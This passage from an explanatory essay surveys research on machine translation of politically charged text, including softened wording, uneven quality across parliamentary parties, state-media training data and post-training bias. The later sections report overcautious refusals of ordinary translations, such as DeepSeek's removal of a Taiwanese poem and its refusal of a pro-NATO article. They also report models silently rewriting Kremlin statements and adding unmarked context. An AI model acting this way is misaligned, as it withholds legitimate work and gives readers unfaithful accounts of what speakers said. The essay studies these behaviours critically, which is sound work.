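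Where no neutral wording exists, the translator can still preserve the ambiguity by picking the less committal form and adding a note such as "The English 'we' does not show whether the audience is included." The reader then knows as much as the original audience did, though the note makes the page slightly clumsier.

Drafters of an authentic text can rarely explain an ambiguity in a footnote. A footnote in the French version of Resolution 242 stating that the English might mean less would have reopened the argument that the wording was meant to settle. Drafters have to choose wording and hope that both sides can accept it. A translator who is only informing readers doesn't need anyone's approval and can add the footnote. Interpreters and subtitlers have no room for one, so they may have to choose between the Māori pronouns *tātou* ("we", including the listener) and *mātou* ("we", excluding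 the listener) before they know which the speaker meant.

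## How machine translation smooths charged language

A translator has to make a choice with the Māori pronouns. Most sentences do have a close translation, but a machine may still write something milder. Smoothing means replacing marked or charged wording with weaker, ordinary wording, whichever side that favours. Human translators did this, for their own reasons, when they translated "military *douzheng*" as "military work". A language model can produce the same phrase without anyone having decided to drop the word.

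### What counts as smoothing

A smoothed translation loses the original's image but generally gets the plain sense right, which distinguishes smoothing from error. "Efforts against corruption" is a smoothed version of 反腐败斗争, since the party is making efforts, whereas "protests against corruption" would be wrong. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) sorts cultural mistakes in machine translation into seven kinds. One of them, literalization, is almost the reverse of smoothing, because the translation keeps an idiom's words but fails to convey its usual meaning, as "notching the boat to find the sword" would in English.

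Smoothing is harder to distinguish from mistranslation when the charged wording is itself the message. Chinese official media use a set phrase as a final warning, 勿谓言之不预, roughly "don't say we didn't warn you". *People's Daily* printed it in December 1978, weeks before China attacked Vietnam. Translating it as "we hope others will take note" would have been a mistranslation as well as smoothing, because it turned a threat into a wish.

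Some readers want mild, simple wording. The foreign firm with party members on its staff, for example, needed to know what the slogan required of those employees, and its manager could know that the translator had rewritten it. Smoothing can produce the same wording, but it happens without the reader's request or knowledge.

Smoothing also differs from political bias, which depends on whose text is being translated. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon found such a difference between parties in the European Parliament. A system could soften every government's language by the same rule, and so show no such bias, but still help some governments more than others. Suppose a system moves every text halfway towards 4 on an invented harshness scale from 0 to 10. A speech at 5 drops to 4.5 and a speech at 10 drops to 7, so the harsher speech is softened six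 times as much.

### Translations that drift towards the middle

The most direct measurement of smoothing concerns politeness rather than politics. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used comments by Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese that native speakers had rated for politeness. On a scale from 0 to 1, "This has already been debated to death" was rated 0.024, while "Oh I believe this was already debated!" was rated 0.465. The researchers trained a scoring model for each language, had Google Translate and several language models translate the comments, and scored the translations.

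Native speakers wrote some comments near both ends of the scale, but translations rarely reached either end, so furious and charming editors sounded more alike in translation. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.23 for comments written in Spanish and 0.17 for English comments translated into Spanish. The figures were 0.20 and 0.13 for Chinese, and 0.20 and 0.09 for Japanese.

Some of that gap may have other causes. The comparison sets translated English comments against different comments by Spanish, Chinese and Japanese speakers, and the English editors may have been less extreme. The scoring models were also trained on native writing, so they may have given middling scores to unfamiliar phrasing in the translations. But the researchers also compared each original's score with its translation's score. For the best system, Google Translate, the average correlation was only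 0.58, where 1 would mean that the differences in style had fully survived.

Asking the models to preserve the style raised the average correlation for politeness from 0.53 to 0.60, and adding well-chosen examples of native writing raised it to 0.70. The largest gain was in Japanese, where the correlation rose from 0.39 with a plain request to 0.70 with the examples. The study used older models such as GPT-4, so the size of the loss may have changed, but the result suggests that part of the loss came from the prompts rather than the models' limits.

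Press conferences are closer to official prose. *Can artificial intelligence mirror the human's emotions?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine interpreting of Chinese press conferences into English by counting words associated with different emotions. Overall, people and machines conveyed sentiment about equally well, but the machines weakened negative emotion and strengthened positive emotion more than people did. This looks more like a bias towards pleasant language than a drift towards the middle, which would have weakened both. Counting words is a crude method, since "fight" is hardly hostile in "fight poverty", and it doesn't measure what listeners understood.

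Machine translation can also weaken warm language. *A Comparative Study of Attitude Resources Between LLM-Based Translation and Human Translation* (2025) found that ChatGPT reproduced the feelings and judgements in Xi's New Year speeches less well than human translators did.

Hostility that relies on hints is probably the easiest to lose. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes a two-stage method, with people checking the results, for preserving insults when translating Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. Even with this method, implicit or context-dependent hostility may disappear, according to the paper. Most hostility in official texts is implicit, because governments seldom use crude insults against each other.

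Euphemisms are already mild, so they leave little to smooth. The danger is that a model won't recognise a euphemism, which makes it unlikely to add a note explaining it. Biyik, Barak and colleagues, in *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, tested whether training a model to detect euphemisms in Turkish or English helps it detect them in the other language. It didn't reliably help, and going from Turkish to English could make detection worse even for euphemisms that the two languages share. The study didn't test translation.

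### Chinese speeches at the United Nations

Gao and Wang (2026), in *A tale of two ‘contexts’*, compared professional interpreters' English versions of 16 Chinese speeches given to the UN General Assembly between 2008 and 2023 with translations by ChatGPT-4o. They looked at pronouns, modal verbs such as "must" and "should", and culturally specific metaphors. Overall, they found that the interpreters amplified the speakers' ideological position, while the model translated more literally and diluted ideological markers.

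The model used fewer personal pronouns. In an example from Asia Research News' *Lingnan University study*, the interpreter said "Vaccination is our powerful weapon against COVID-19" and ChatGPT wrote "Vaccines are a powerful weapon against the pandemic." The model's sentence is cooler, but it didn't weaken the original. Chinese often leaves pronouns out, and the researchers describe "our" as the interpreter's addition, which made the speech warmer.

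In a sentence about improving the global response to COVID-19, the interpreter used "We need to", while ChatGPT wrote that "International joint prevention and control must be strengthened." "Must" is stricter than "need to", so the interpreter's wording is softer in that respect, but ChatGPT's passive omits who has to act. The interpreter's choice resembles what Pan and colleagues found in official translations, where orders to officials became "we need to".

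The metaphors are much clearer evidence that the machine smooths language. ChatGPT reduced 52.63% of them to their plain sense, while interpreters kept the image and also conveyed its meaning in 31.6% of cases. Those percentages match 10 and 6 out of 19, so there may have been few metaphors.

Interpreters' English is an awkward standard for judging machine translation. Delegations often give interpreters a written translation of a prepared speech in advance, so some of the English attributed to them may be the government's own. When the machine's version differs from the interpreter's, only checking both against the Chinese original can show which one departs from it.

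One sentence shows the changes at close range. The speaker used the traditional Chinese image of people travelling in the same boat.

| Part of the sentence | Human interpreter | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | "We are called upon" | nobody in particular |
| Where the demand comes from | "by our times" | "the objective demands of our time" |
| What to do | "to unite as one and work together" | "Working together" |
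| The benefit | "for mutual benefit and win-win progress" | "achieving mutual benefits and win-win outcomes" |
| The image | "like passengers in the same boat" | omitted |

Passengers in one boat will drown together if it sinks. "Working together" implies no shared danger and could describe any business partnership, so the model lost part of the argument as well as the imagery. It also dropped "we" and the call to "unite as one". "Win-win" stayed in both versions, probably because it is a set phrase with a familiar English equivalent.

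The interpreter also smoothed the text, replacing "objective demands" with something more natural. The phrase is odd English, but it sounds Marxist, since party writing treats the direction of history as an objective fact rather than anyone's preference. The model almost certainly took it directly from the Chinese. A version that kept both the jargon and the image might be: "The objective demands of our time are that we help one another, like passengers in the same boat, for mutual benefit and win-win outcomes." It is clumsier than either the model's or the interpreter's version.

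Figurative language was also a weak point in another study. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had seven language models translate English marketing emails into 15 languages, and five native speakers of each language rated the results from 0 to 3. References to holidays averaged 2.20 and other cultural concepts 2.19, but idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45. Idioms were also the most likely to be left in English.

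A translator can name or describe a holiday, but a pun or slogan depends on its wording. The comparison supports only limited conclusions, though, because the emails contained only four puns and four idioms, and a low score can mean nonsense or clumsiness as easily as smoothing. The best model for whole emails, GPT-5, averaged 2.10.

### The pull of common words

One explanation for smoothing is that translation systems overuse wording that is common in their training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human translators render a charged word as "efforts" 60% of the time and "struggle" 40%. A system that learns those proportions perfectly and always picks the likelier word will write "efforts" every time. Developers can instead have the system choose at random according to the probabilities, but a common setting, a temperature of 0.5, squares the probabilities first. The ratio becomes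 0.36 to 0.16, which raises the share of "efforts" to 69%. In both cases the output is less varied than the translations the system learned from.

Researchers have shown this effect for vocabulary in general. Lai, Ploeger and colleagues explain in *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* that neural systems amplify the lexical biases in their training data, which leaves their language artificially poor. They add that attempts to restore variety can make translations less accurate.

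Language models have improved on those systems. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) reports that by 2021 newer neural networks already preserved more variety than their predecessors, and that in 2025 Kong and Macken found language models produced more varied text than specialised translation systems. The language models' output was still clearly distinguishable from human writing. Human translations have a milder form of the same problem. The paper cites Mona Baker's 1993 observation that they tend to be simpler and more conventional than their originals.

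The variety of vocabulary in a machine translation can also depend on the source language. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) measured this variety in large collections of web text machine-translated into English. Text from Kinyarwanda, spoken mainly in Rwanda, was the least varied on every measure, while text from Hungarian and Javanese was relatively varied. The collections differed in size and content, which may explain much of the gap.

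The idea that the preference for common words removes political charge is still conjecture. Common words are often bland, but official set phrases are common too, so a model trained on thousands of uses of "one country, two systems" will keep the phrase. The preference should do the most damage to charged wording that is new or rare, such as a fresh insult or an altered slogan, which is where readers most need the exact word.

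### Training models to be agreeable

Post-training is another possible explanation, since raters may prefer answers that read well and offend nobody. A rater who can't read Chinese sees only that "military work" is better English than "military struggle". After training on many such comparisons, a model could learn to produce smooth wording even when the original is rough.

Post-training can make a model refuse to translate. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that safety-tuned models sometimes refused toxic text, and that a model further trained for translation refused less often. The positive tilt that Zhang and colleagues measured in machine interpreting would also be consistent with an effect of post-training.

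The evidence that models soften charged language, as opposed to refusing to translate it, is weak. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found almost no sanitising when models translated material for criminal courts, where the details are often much uglier than anything in a communiqué. That counts against a general habit of sanitising, but it doesn't rule out subtler changes, since a model can translate every detail of a crime and still turn "struggle" into "efforts".

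The claim that post-training smooths political language is a plausible guess until somebody tests it on official prose. A good test would be to have one model translate the same charged speeches before and after post-training, then compare the translations.

### Missing context

A system that translates one sentence at a time can't detect that a phrase is a slogan. A sensible translator who saw "great struggle" once might read it as slightly inflated prose and tone it down, but would hesitate after seeing it ten times in one report. Older systems had this limitation by design, and a current model has it whenever a user pastes in a single paragraph.

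Gao and Wang partly tested this explanation by telling ChatGPT each speaker's position, institution and broader political stance, along with the year and the audience. The model still dropped over half of the metaphors, so a lack of information about the occasion can't be the whole cause.

To recognize phrases that a speaker's party has repeated for years, a model would need earlier documents or good recall of them from training, because the speaker's identity alone doesn't reveal those phrases. Whether supplying earlier documents would reduce the smoothing of set phrases is an open question. Researchers could test this easily by translating the same paragraph alone, within its document, and alongside earlier speeches that use the same phrase.

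### Softened English in the training data

A model may also have learned smoothing from human translators. Its training data contains Chinese documents paired with official English translations, which Pan and colleagues found are often gentler than the originals. If a model repeatedly sees 干部 ("cadres") paired with "officials", it will learn to translate it that way.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Lost in Literalism* that models can pick up habits from the paired translations used to train them, although the habit in this study was excessive literalness rather than smoothing. Expert translators examined 500 sampled training pairs and found that over a fifth of the text was unnaturally literal in 40.4% of the English–Chinese pairs and 34.2% of the German–English pairs. When the researchers polished the training translations and trained two small models on them, the models' translations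 became more natural.

Those results show that the style of training pairs affects the style of translations. Nobody has shown that official English in the training pairs affects how models translate political terms. A straightforward test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the official pairs and one without, and see which writes "cadres".

Literalness and smoothing are opposite errors, so correcting one can worsen the other. Li and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to polish its own Chinese translations cut the share of markedly unnatural documents from 43% to 25%. That is an improvement for a news article, but "dare to struggle" is also unnatural English, and a model instructed to polish could change it for that reason.

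The researchers also filtered out training pairs that language models scored as unlikely. Faithful translations of slogans from another political culture are unlikely almost by definition, so such a filter could remove the examples that teach a model to keep those slogans.

### Cultural knowledge can increase drift

Translation can also make a text harsher. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025; presented at the LREC language-resources conference in 2026) examines label drift, which occurs when readers would put a translation in a different category from the original. The study used English tweets that people had sorted into four levels of depression, and others sorted by type of irony. Six systems translated the tweets into Bengali and Greek. Three language models then labelled the translations by majority vote, and native speakers checked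 a sample and the unclear cases.

Translation preserved roughly 76% to 89% of labels for severe depression, but only about half of those for mild depression. Kabir and colleagues conclude that translation tends to inflate severity, which is the reverse of smoothing. Translation preserved irony less well. It almost never kept the label for miscellaneous irony, and all six systems had trouble with situational irony.

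The labelling makes it hard to know how much of this drift happened in translation. People labelled the English tweets, while models labelled the Bengali and Greek translations. If those models label tweets as depressed more readily than people do, the figures will show drift even where the translation is perfect. That may be why tweets lost the "non-depressed" label at similar rates under Google Translate and Claude Sonnet 4, two very different systems.

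Comparing two instructions avoids most of that difficulty, because the same models labelled both sets of results. One instruction simply asked for a translation. The other tried to draw on the model's cultural knowledge by asking it to translate as a married, educated, middle-class man under 50 from the country concerned. Agreement with the original labels was lower with the cultural instruction by an average of 0.0085, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This difference is statistically reliable but tiny, and it came mainly from Greek.

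With the cultural instruction, "I feel uneasy" could become "this is driving me crazy", while "suicide" could become "dark thoughts". A model that tries to write what a local person would say may make one sentence stronger and the next milder, so the average intensity can stay almost the same while single translations change a great deal. A request to make a party slogan sound natural to British readers would risk the same changes.

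Cultural knowledge doesn't necessarily help with allusions, either. One tweet included "I'm not a Lohan anymore", which refers to the actress Lindsay Lohan's public troubles and means roughly that the writer has left a bad period behind. The translations didn't convey this, even with an instruction to take a local perspective. An allusion to one of Mao's speeches would be at least as obscure to most readers abroad.

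### Moral language that survived

*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) provides the best evidence against widespread smoothing. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. Many were about politics, including Black Lives Matter and an American election. People had already labelled the posts for five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

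Skórski trained one set of classifiers to find those concerns in the English posts and another to find them in the Polish translations. Each classifier was scored by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random post with the label above a random post without it. For care in the Reddit posts, the AUC was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. Most gaps across the collection were between about 0.01 and 0.02, so the translations kept almost all the information the classifiers needed.

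The instructions probably partly explain this result. They told the model to "preserve tone exactly", including slang, sarcasm and aggression, and gave Polish equivalents for English swear words. Skórski refined them on samples of about 200 posts per topic before translating the rest. The model followed them but occasionally went too far, as when it replaced "sleeping with her" with something cruder. A post-trained model can evidently write offensive language when asked.

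This test could still miss consistent smoothing. Suppose the model had changed every "disgusting" into the Polish for "unpleasant". A classifier trained on the Polish posts would learn that "unpleasant" signals moral disapproval and score about as well as before, even though the Polish text would be much milder. Claude Sonnet also evaluated a sample of the translations and found no problems in 94.6% of them, but it belongs to the same model family as the translator and may overlook the same problems.

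The score for authority, the concern closest to the subject of official texts, fell the most, from 0.791 to 0.759 in posts about American politics and from 0.875 to 0.828 in posts about All Lives Matter. Skórski attributes this to differences in how Polish people express authority. But the Polish texts were translations of English posts, so wording lost in translation seems at least as likely a cause.

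The study covers social media only, and Skórski warns that parliamentary text may need separate testing. An angry post usually expresses anger in several ways, with insults, capital letters and a hashtag, and the instructions kept hashtags and capitals unchanged. If translation removes one cue, a reader or classifier still has the others. In an official text, the charge may depend on a single verb, such as *renshi dao* or *chengren* ("acknowledges" or "recognises"), or on an adverb like the one Hu added to Deng's formula in 2009.

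Social media posts can also largely be understood on their own, while official phrases often get their force from earlier documents. A classifier that reads one text at a time could not detect that "patriots governing Hong Kong" had been added alongside an older promise. An angry tweet also has no approved Polish translation, so a model translating it has no softened official wording to copy.

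## Political bias and refusals in machine translation

Political bias, unlike smoothing, is a systematic difference in translation that depends on politics. The difference may depend on whose words the system translates, the language it translates them into, or who made the model. A system that softens American threats but not Russian ones is biased in this sense. So is one that refuses to translate criticism of its developer's government but translates similar criticism of other governments.

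### Why one bad translation isn't enough

A single loaded translation is not enough to show political bias. If a model translates a Russian minister's promise to "respond" as a promise to "retaliate", it may be biased against Russia, but it may also translate French ministers the same way, or it may have produced the word by chance, since many systems choose words partly at random. A tester has to translate many comparable sentences from both countries and count how often "retaliate" appears. If it appeared in 30 of 100 Russian sentences and 28 of 100 French ones, the difference would be too small to suggest bias, while a difference of 30 to 5 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The Russian ministers might still have been angrier, which the tester can rule out as an explanation by keeping each sentence the same and changing only the country's name.

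Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, tested DeepL, a specialised translation system, on two German sentences from an educational website. Both sentences said that one thing "stands above" another. In DeepL's English, the left holds that the freedom of the general public "takes precedence" over individual freedom, while for the right individual freedom "is prioritised" over social equality. Sharkey thinks the first wording makes the left's view sound natural and the second makes the right's view sound imposed. One pair of verbs is weak evidence for this, especially as the nouns differ too.

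Another of Sharkey's swaps shows how easily a tester can misread the result. When Sharkey changed a daughter called Monika in a German short story into a son called Max, DeepL switched from "mother" and "father" to "mum" and "dad". This looked like an effect of gender, but when Sharkey tried the name Theodore, DeepL used "mother" and "father" again. The informality of "Max" had probably caused the change.

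### Parties in the European Parliament

The largest test of political bias in translation uses speeches from the European Parliament and their existing human translations. Lerner and Yvon matched speeches from 2009 to 2011 sentence by sentence in 21 languages and labeled each one with the speaker's party group. Their test set contains 23,386 sentences from 2011. Each model translated these from every language into the other 20, producing almost ten million translations across 420 language pairs.

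They tested five open models, which anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. They scored the results against human reference translations using two automatic measures. BLEU counts the words and short phrases that a machine translation shares with the reference. COMET is a trained model that estimates quality from the source text, the machine translation and the reference.

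Raw scores from different language pairs aren't comparable. The largest model's BLEU score was about 49 from Spanish into English and about 16 from Spanish into Estonian, partly because the measure suits some languages better than others. Lerner and Yvon therefore ranked the parties within each language pair and combined the ranks with a Borda count, a voting method that gives the lowest-scoring party 0 points, the next 1, and so on. This invented example has three parties and three language pairs.

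| Language pair | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 41.0 (2 points) | 40.0 (1 point) | 39.0 (0 points) |
| French to Finnish | 17.0 (1 point) | 17.5 (2 points) | 16.0 (0 points) |
| Polish to Estonian | 15.0 (2 points) | 14.9 (1 point) | 14.0 (0 points) |
| Average points | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0 |

If a system treated the three parties evenly, their ranks would vary at random and each would average 1 point. The real test had eight groups, so points ran from 0 to 7 and even treatment would give each group an average of 3.5. These are the averages for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The groups are listed roughly from left to right.

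| Group | Borda count from BLEU | Borda count from COMET |
|---|---|---|
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party (centre right) | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 3.33 | 3.44 |
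| Non-attached members | 2.00 | 2.40 |

All five models did best on the large centre-left and centre-right groups and on the liberals. They did badly on the far left and on the non-attached members, who belonged to no group and included much of the far right. The models favoured neither the left nor the right. The two Llama models' Borda counts had a correlation of 0.98, although the larger model translated better overall.

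The Greens score close to even on BLEU but near the bottom on COMET, possibly because COMET is itself trained on data and may judge some subjects or styles less accurately. It could therefore add its own bias to the bias being measured. The far left's poor result is more reliable because it appears on both measures.

A Borda count also hides the size of the gaps, because a party that scores slightly lower than the others in almost every language pair gets nearly the same count as one that scores much lower. When the largest model translated into English, the average BLEU score was 41.59 for the Socialists and Democrats and 39.76 for the far left, a gap that a reader would probably not notice in a single speech. The gap was wider in translation into German, where the Conservatives and Reformists scored 26.01 and the non-attached members 22.32. In Estonian, the non-attached members scored slightly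 higher than the Socialists and Democrats.

Subject matter could explain some of the difference, since a speech about fishing quotas may be harder to translate than one about democracy. Lerner and Yvon used parliamentary committees as a stand-in for topics and found that party still had a separate effect in most language pairs. Committees are only a rough guide to topic, though, since the sample sentence in their paper is about freedom of the press but is labelled with the transport committee.

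They similarly checked for the language each member originally spoke. When translations were scored with COMET, party still mattered in over 400 of the 420 language pairs for every model, but with BLEU it mattered in only 179 pairs for the smaller Qwen model.

No human judged the translations, and the researchers want a smaller human evaluation to confirm the results before anyone acts on them. The speeches are old, and the models are modest by current standards. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters improved the translations but didn't make the treatment of parties more even. Size alone may therefore not solve the problem, though the test doesn't show how today's strongest models would do.

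A translation can also score low without making the speaker sound worse. It may have left out an insult, softened a demand, or only used a different word for "budget". The uneven quality found in the study is a political bias because readers get a less reliable version of some parties' words, but the study doesn't show that the models changed those parties' positions.

### The language of the reader

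A model's political slant can also depend on the language it writes in. *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation of Controversial Texts* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) compares how three models translate politically sensitive texts between Hebrew and English, including terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", the Israeli government's name for the West Bank. ChatGPT-4 tended to moderate texts in a left-leaning direction when translating into English and leaned right when translating into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 stayed closer to the source.

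ChatGPT-4 seems to adapt to whatever wording is usual in the target language. A model with a fixed political opinion should instead favor the same side whether translating into Hebrew or English. International news in English normally uses "West Bank", for instance, while "Judea and Samaria" is common in Israeli official usage. A model that follows local habits translates each side's statements into the other's vocabulary, so both publics may underestimate how much they disagree. The other two models did better on the same task, so the slant isn't an unavoidable result of translating between Hebrew and English, though all three models are now old.

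Place names are especially prone to this problem. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch found that models asked about territorial disputes tended to favour the claims of the country whose language the question was in (cited in Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, *We're Cooked!*, 2026).

In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) asked a model to analyze a document from Ukrainian civil society, giving equivalent instructions in either Russian or Ukrainian. The two analyses differed substantially in rhetoric and conclusions, and the Russian one echoed narratives common in Russian state discourse. Gorovaia and colleagues describe this as a study of translation, but the model was asked to interpret the document, not translate it. The study used only one document, so it illustrates the effect of the instruction language but does not measure it.

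Political bias still matters for translators' notes, because a note on a loaded term is a short piece of analysis. A model could translate "special military operation" identically for two readers and then explain it differently to each. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) reports that when a range of popular models described politically prominent people in the six official languages of the United Nations, moral judgements differed between models from different regions and between one model's answers in different languages. A note explaining who Mao was could vary in the same way, even if the translation was good.

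### Guessing which language the enemy speaks

In September 2026, Gorovaia and colleagues published a test of eight newer models from the United States, China and France, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v4 Flash and Mistral Large. They asked the models to translate a recipe written in English into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming the language. Each request was in one of 17 languages. Some recipes were for a national dish, such as Ukrainian borscht, and others were for pancakes.

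A translator who received such a request would probably ask which language the client meant, but the models usually guessed. All eight models chose Russian for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, Arabic for requests in Hebrew, Spanish for requests in Portuguese, and Lao for requests in Thai. The last two choices may reflect geography more than hostility. Russian was by far the most common choice overall. No model, including the Chinese ones, defaulted to the main language of its maker's country.

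Gorovaia and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 11 pairings of request language and output language, compared with 25 for GPT-5 and around 40 for most of the Chinese models. GPT-5 and Claude asked for clarification most often. Kimi K3, Mistral Large, DeepSeek and GLM-5 most often gave explicit reasons for their choices, usually about war, occupation or colonisation, while Qwen 3.7 Plus rarely did.

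The experiment was smaller than its total of 15,680 responses suggests. Each model received 196 different requests, and the researchers repeated each one ten times at a temperature of 0. At that setting a model normally picks the most likely word each time, so many of the repeats will have been near copies. Another model, GPT-4o, sorted the responses. The researchers present the results as descriptive and warn against treating a choice of language as a political opinion. Russian is also the most widely shared second language among the post-Soviet countries in the test, which could make it a likely guess for reasons unrelated to enemies.

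This experiment shows that models will often settle a political question silently when the instruction leaves it open. It doesn't show how a model would translate a communiqué, because people who want an official text translated normally name the target language. But official texts contain similar gaps. For example, a government may condemn "external forces" and deliberately avoid naming a country. None of these studies tested that case, but a model that wrote "the United States" in a summary would be making the same kind of guess, and the reader wouldn't know that the government had chosen not to name a country.

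### Refusals, deletions and additions

Sharkey distinguishes two sources of ideology in machine translation. "Mass ideology" comes from the training data, which contains the habits and prejudices of the many people who wrote and translated it. "Elite ideology" comes from the model's developers, who add restrictions on its output after the initial training, often under pressure from governments, investors or the press. DeepL's word choices are examples of mass ideology, while refusals mostly come from elite ideology.

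To measure refusals, Sharkey asked models to translate texts in line with a named ideology, such as feminism, communism or fascism. GPT-4 refused 14 of 33 requests in late 2023. GPT-4o refused 2 of 41 in 2025, but it distanced itself from the far-right, fascist and anti-feminist requests when it complied with them. DeepSeek refused requests for translations that opposed the Chinese Communist Party, favoured NATO, or were "progressive" or "syndicalist". It may have refused the "syndicalist" request because syndicalists want workers' unions to hold power, and China bans independent unions.

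The fall from 42% to 5% is large, but the two sets of requests differed in size and Sharkey counted only one response per request. The requests also asked for slanted translations. GPT-4 refused the far-right one on the grounds that its function was to provide accurate and neutral translations, which is a reasonable answer from a translator. The figures therefore show that ChatGPT came to refuse fewer requests to slant a text, but they don't measure how often it refused to translate a text as written.

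Sharkey's other examples of DeepSeek refusals do involve ordinary translation. When asked to put a poem by the Taiwanese writer Tseng Kuei-hai into English, DeepSeek produced a competent version that ended with a call to embrace democracy and freedom. Within seconds the translation disappeared, and DeepSeek displayed a message saying that the request was beyond its current scope. The timing suggests that a separate filter checked the finished text and removed it. If so, someone running the same model without the filter might have been able to keep the translation.

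DeepSeek also translated into Chinese an article by the American economist Jeffrey Sachs that blames NATO's expansion for the war in Ukraine, but refused to translate a comparable article that was strongly pro-NATO. Although the two articles could differ in many ways besides their politics, the refusal is consistent with DeepSeek's other refusals and with a 2024 Chinese technical standard, which requires AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that could subvert state power. An analyst who used DeepSeek to follow the debate about NATO could get translations of only one side.

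Refusals by American companies' models can also have political effects, even if nobody intended them. For example, a rule against discussing controversial politicians protects those who don't want to be discussed. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) investigated whether the safeguards in ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's chatbot might withhold information that the Russian government considers harmful to itself.

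The GDELT Project, which monitors and translates news from around the world, complains in *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* that language models decline to translate news passages that conflict with their built-in values, whereas older systems translated whatever they received. The post calls those older systems neutral, which is too generous because they learned their wording from human translators.

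Changes that the reader can't see are worse than refusals. According to GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins to Encode Values*, models have rewritten Kremlin statements so that they praised the Ukrainian government and condemned Putin. They have also added a sentence of context to a Russian government claim without marking it as a translator's note, so readers would attribute the sentence to the Russian government. GDELT gives no figures for how often this happens, and its posts are undated, so they show only that it has happened.

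In the recipe study, which gives the most recent evidence on refusals, all eight models rarely refused, though DeepSeek and Claude did so slightly more than the others. But a recipe isn't a sensitive document, even when the request mentions an enemy. Gorovaia and colleagues also cite 2026 research by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu on Chinese models that refuse certain political questions. None of these studies measured how often current models refuse to translate a speech, law or communiqué. Whether a model should ever refuse to translate one depends on the rule its developer wants it to follow.

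### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that governments affect models through training data. They collected Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models.

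Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other people had copied the text across the web. A developer who removed official websites from the training data would therefore miss most of the matching documents.

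To test the effect, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an older open model with 13 billion parameters, on different sets of Chinese documents. They then gave each version the same kind of English post-training, so differences between the versions should come from the documents. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects in the same direction. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and cited "people's democracy".

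The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, and found that models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. But state media in different languages do use different wording, which models can learn. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state-media articles, includes Russian sources that report 96.77% support in the 2014 referendum in Crimea and Ukrainian sources that call the outcome an "illegitimate annexation".

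Waight and colleagues tested answers to questions, so their results may not apply to translation. A model that praises a government might still translate its critics accurately, because the source text limits how much the model's bias can affect the output. Bias can have more effect in summaries and notes, and where a source term has several possible translations, as *douzheng* ("struggle") does.

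### The effect of post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that the preferences come mainly from post-training. They compared seven open models before and after post-training. Each model read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one in which a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and name order, and asked which country had acted less justifiably. They kept the 31 scenarios in which models answered both questions consistently.

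Before post-training, most of the models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its odds of favouring China over another country were about 0.9 to 1 before post-training and about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The fourth, Yi, moved slightly away from China.

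Six out of seven is fairly weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur 12.5% of the time if each model had moved at random. Of the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, while the other three were near neutral or slightly against it. When Qwen had to explain its reasoning before answering, its preference shrank to odds of about 2.3 to 1, and the answers it gave were split almost evenly between China and the other countries.

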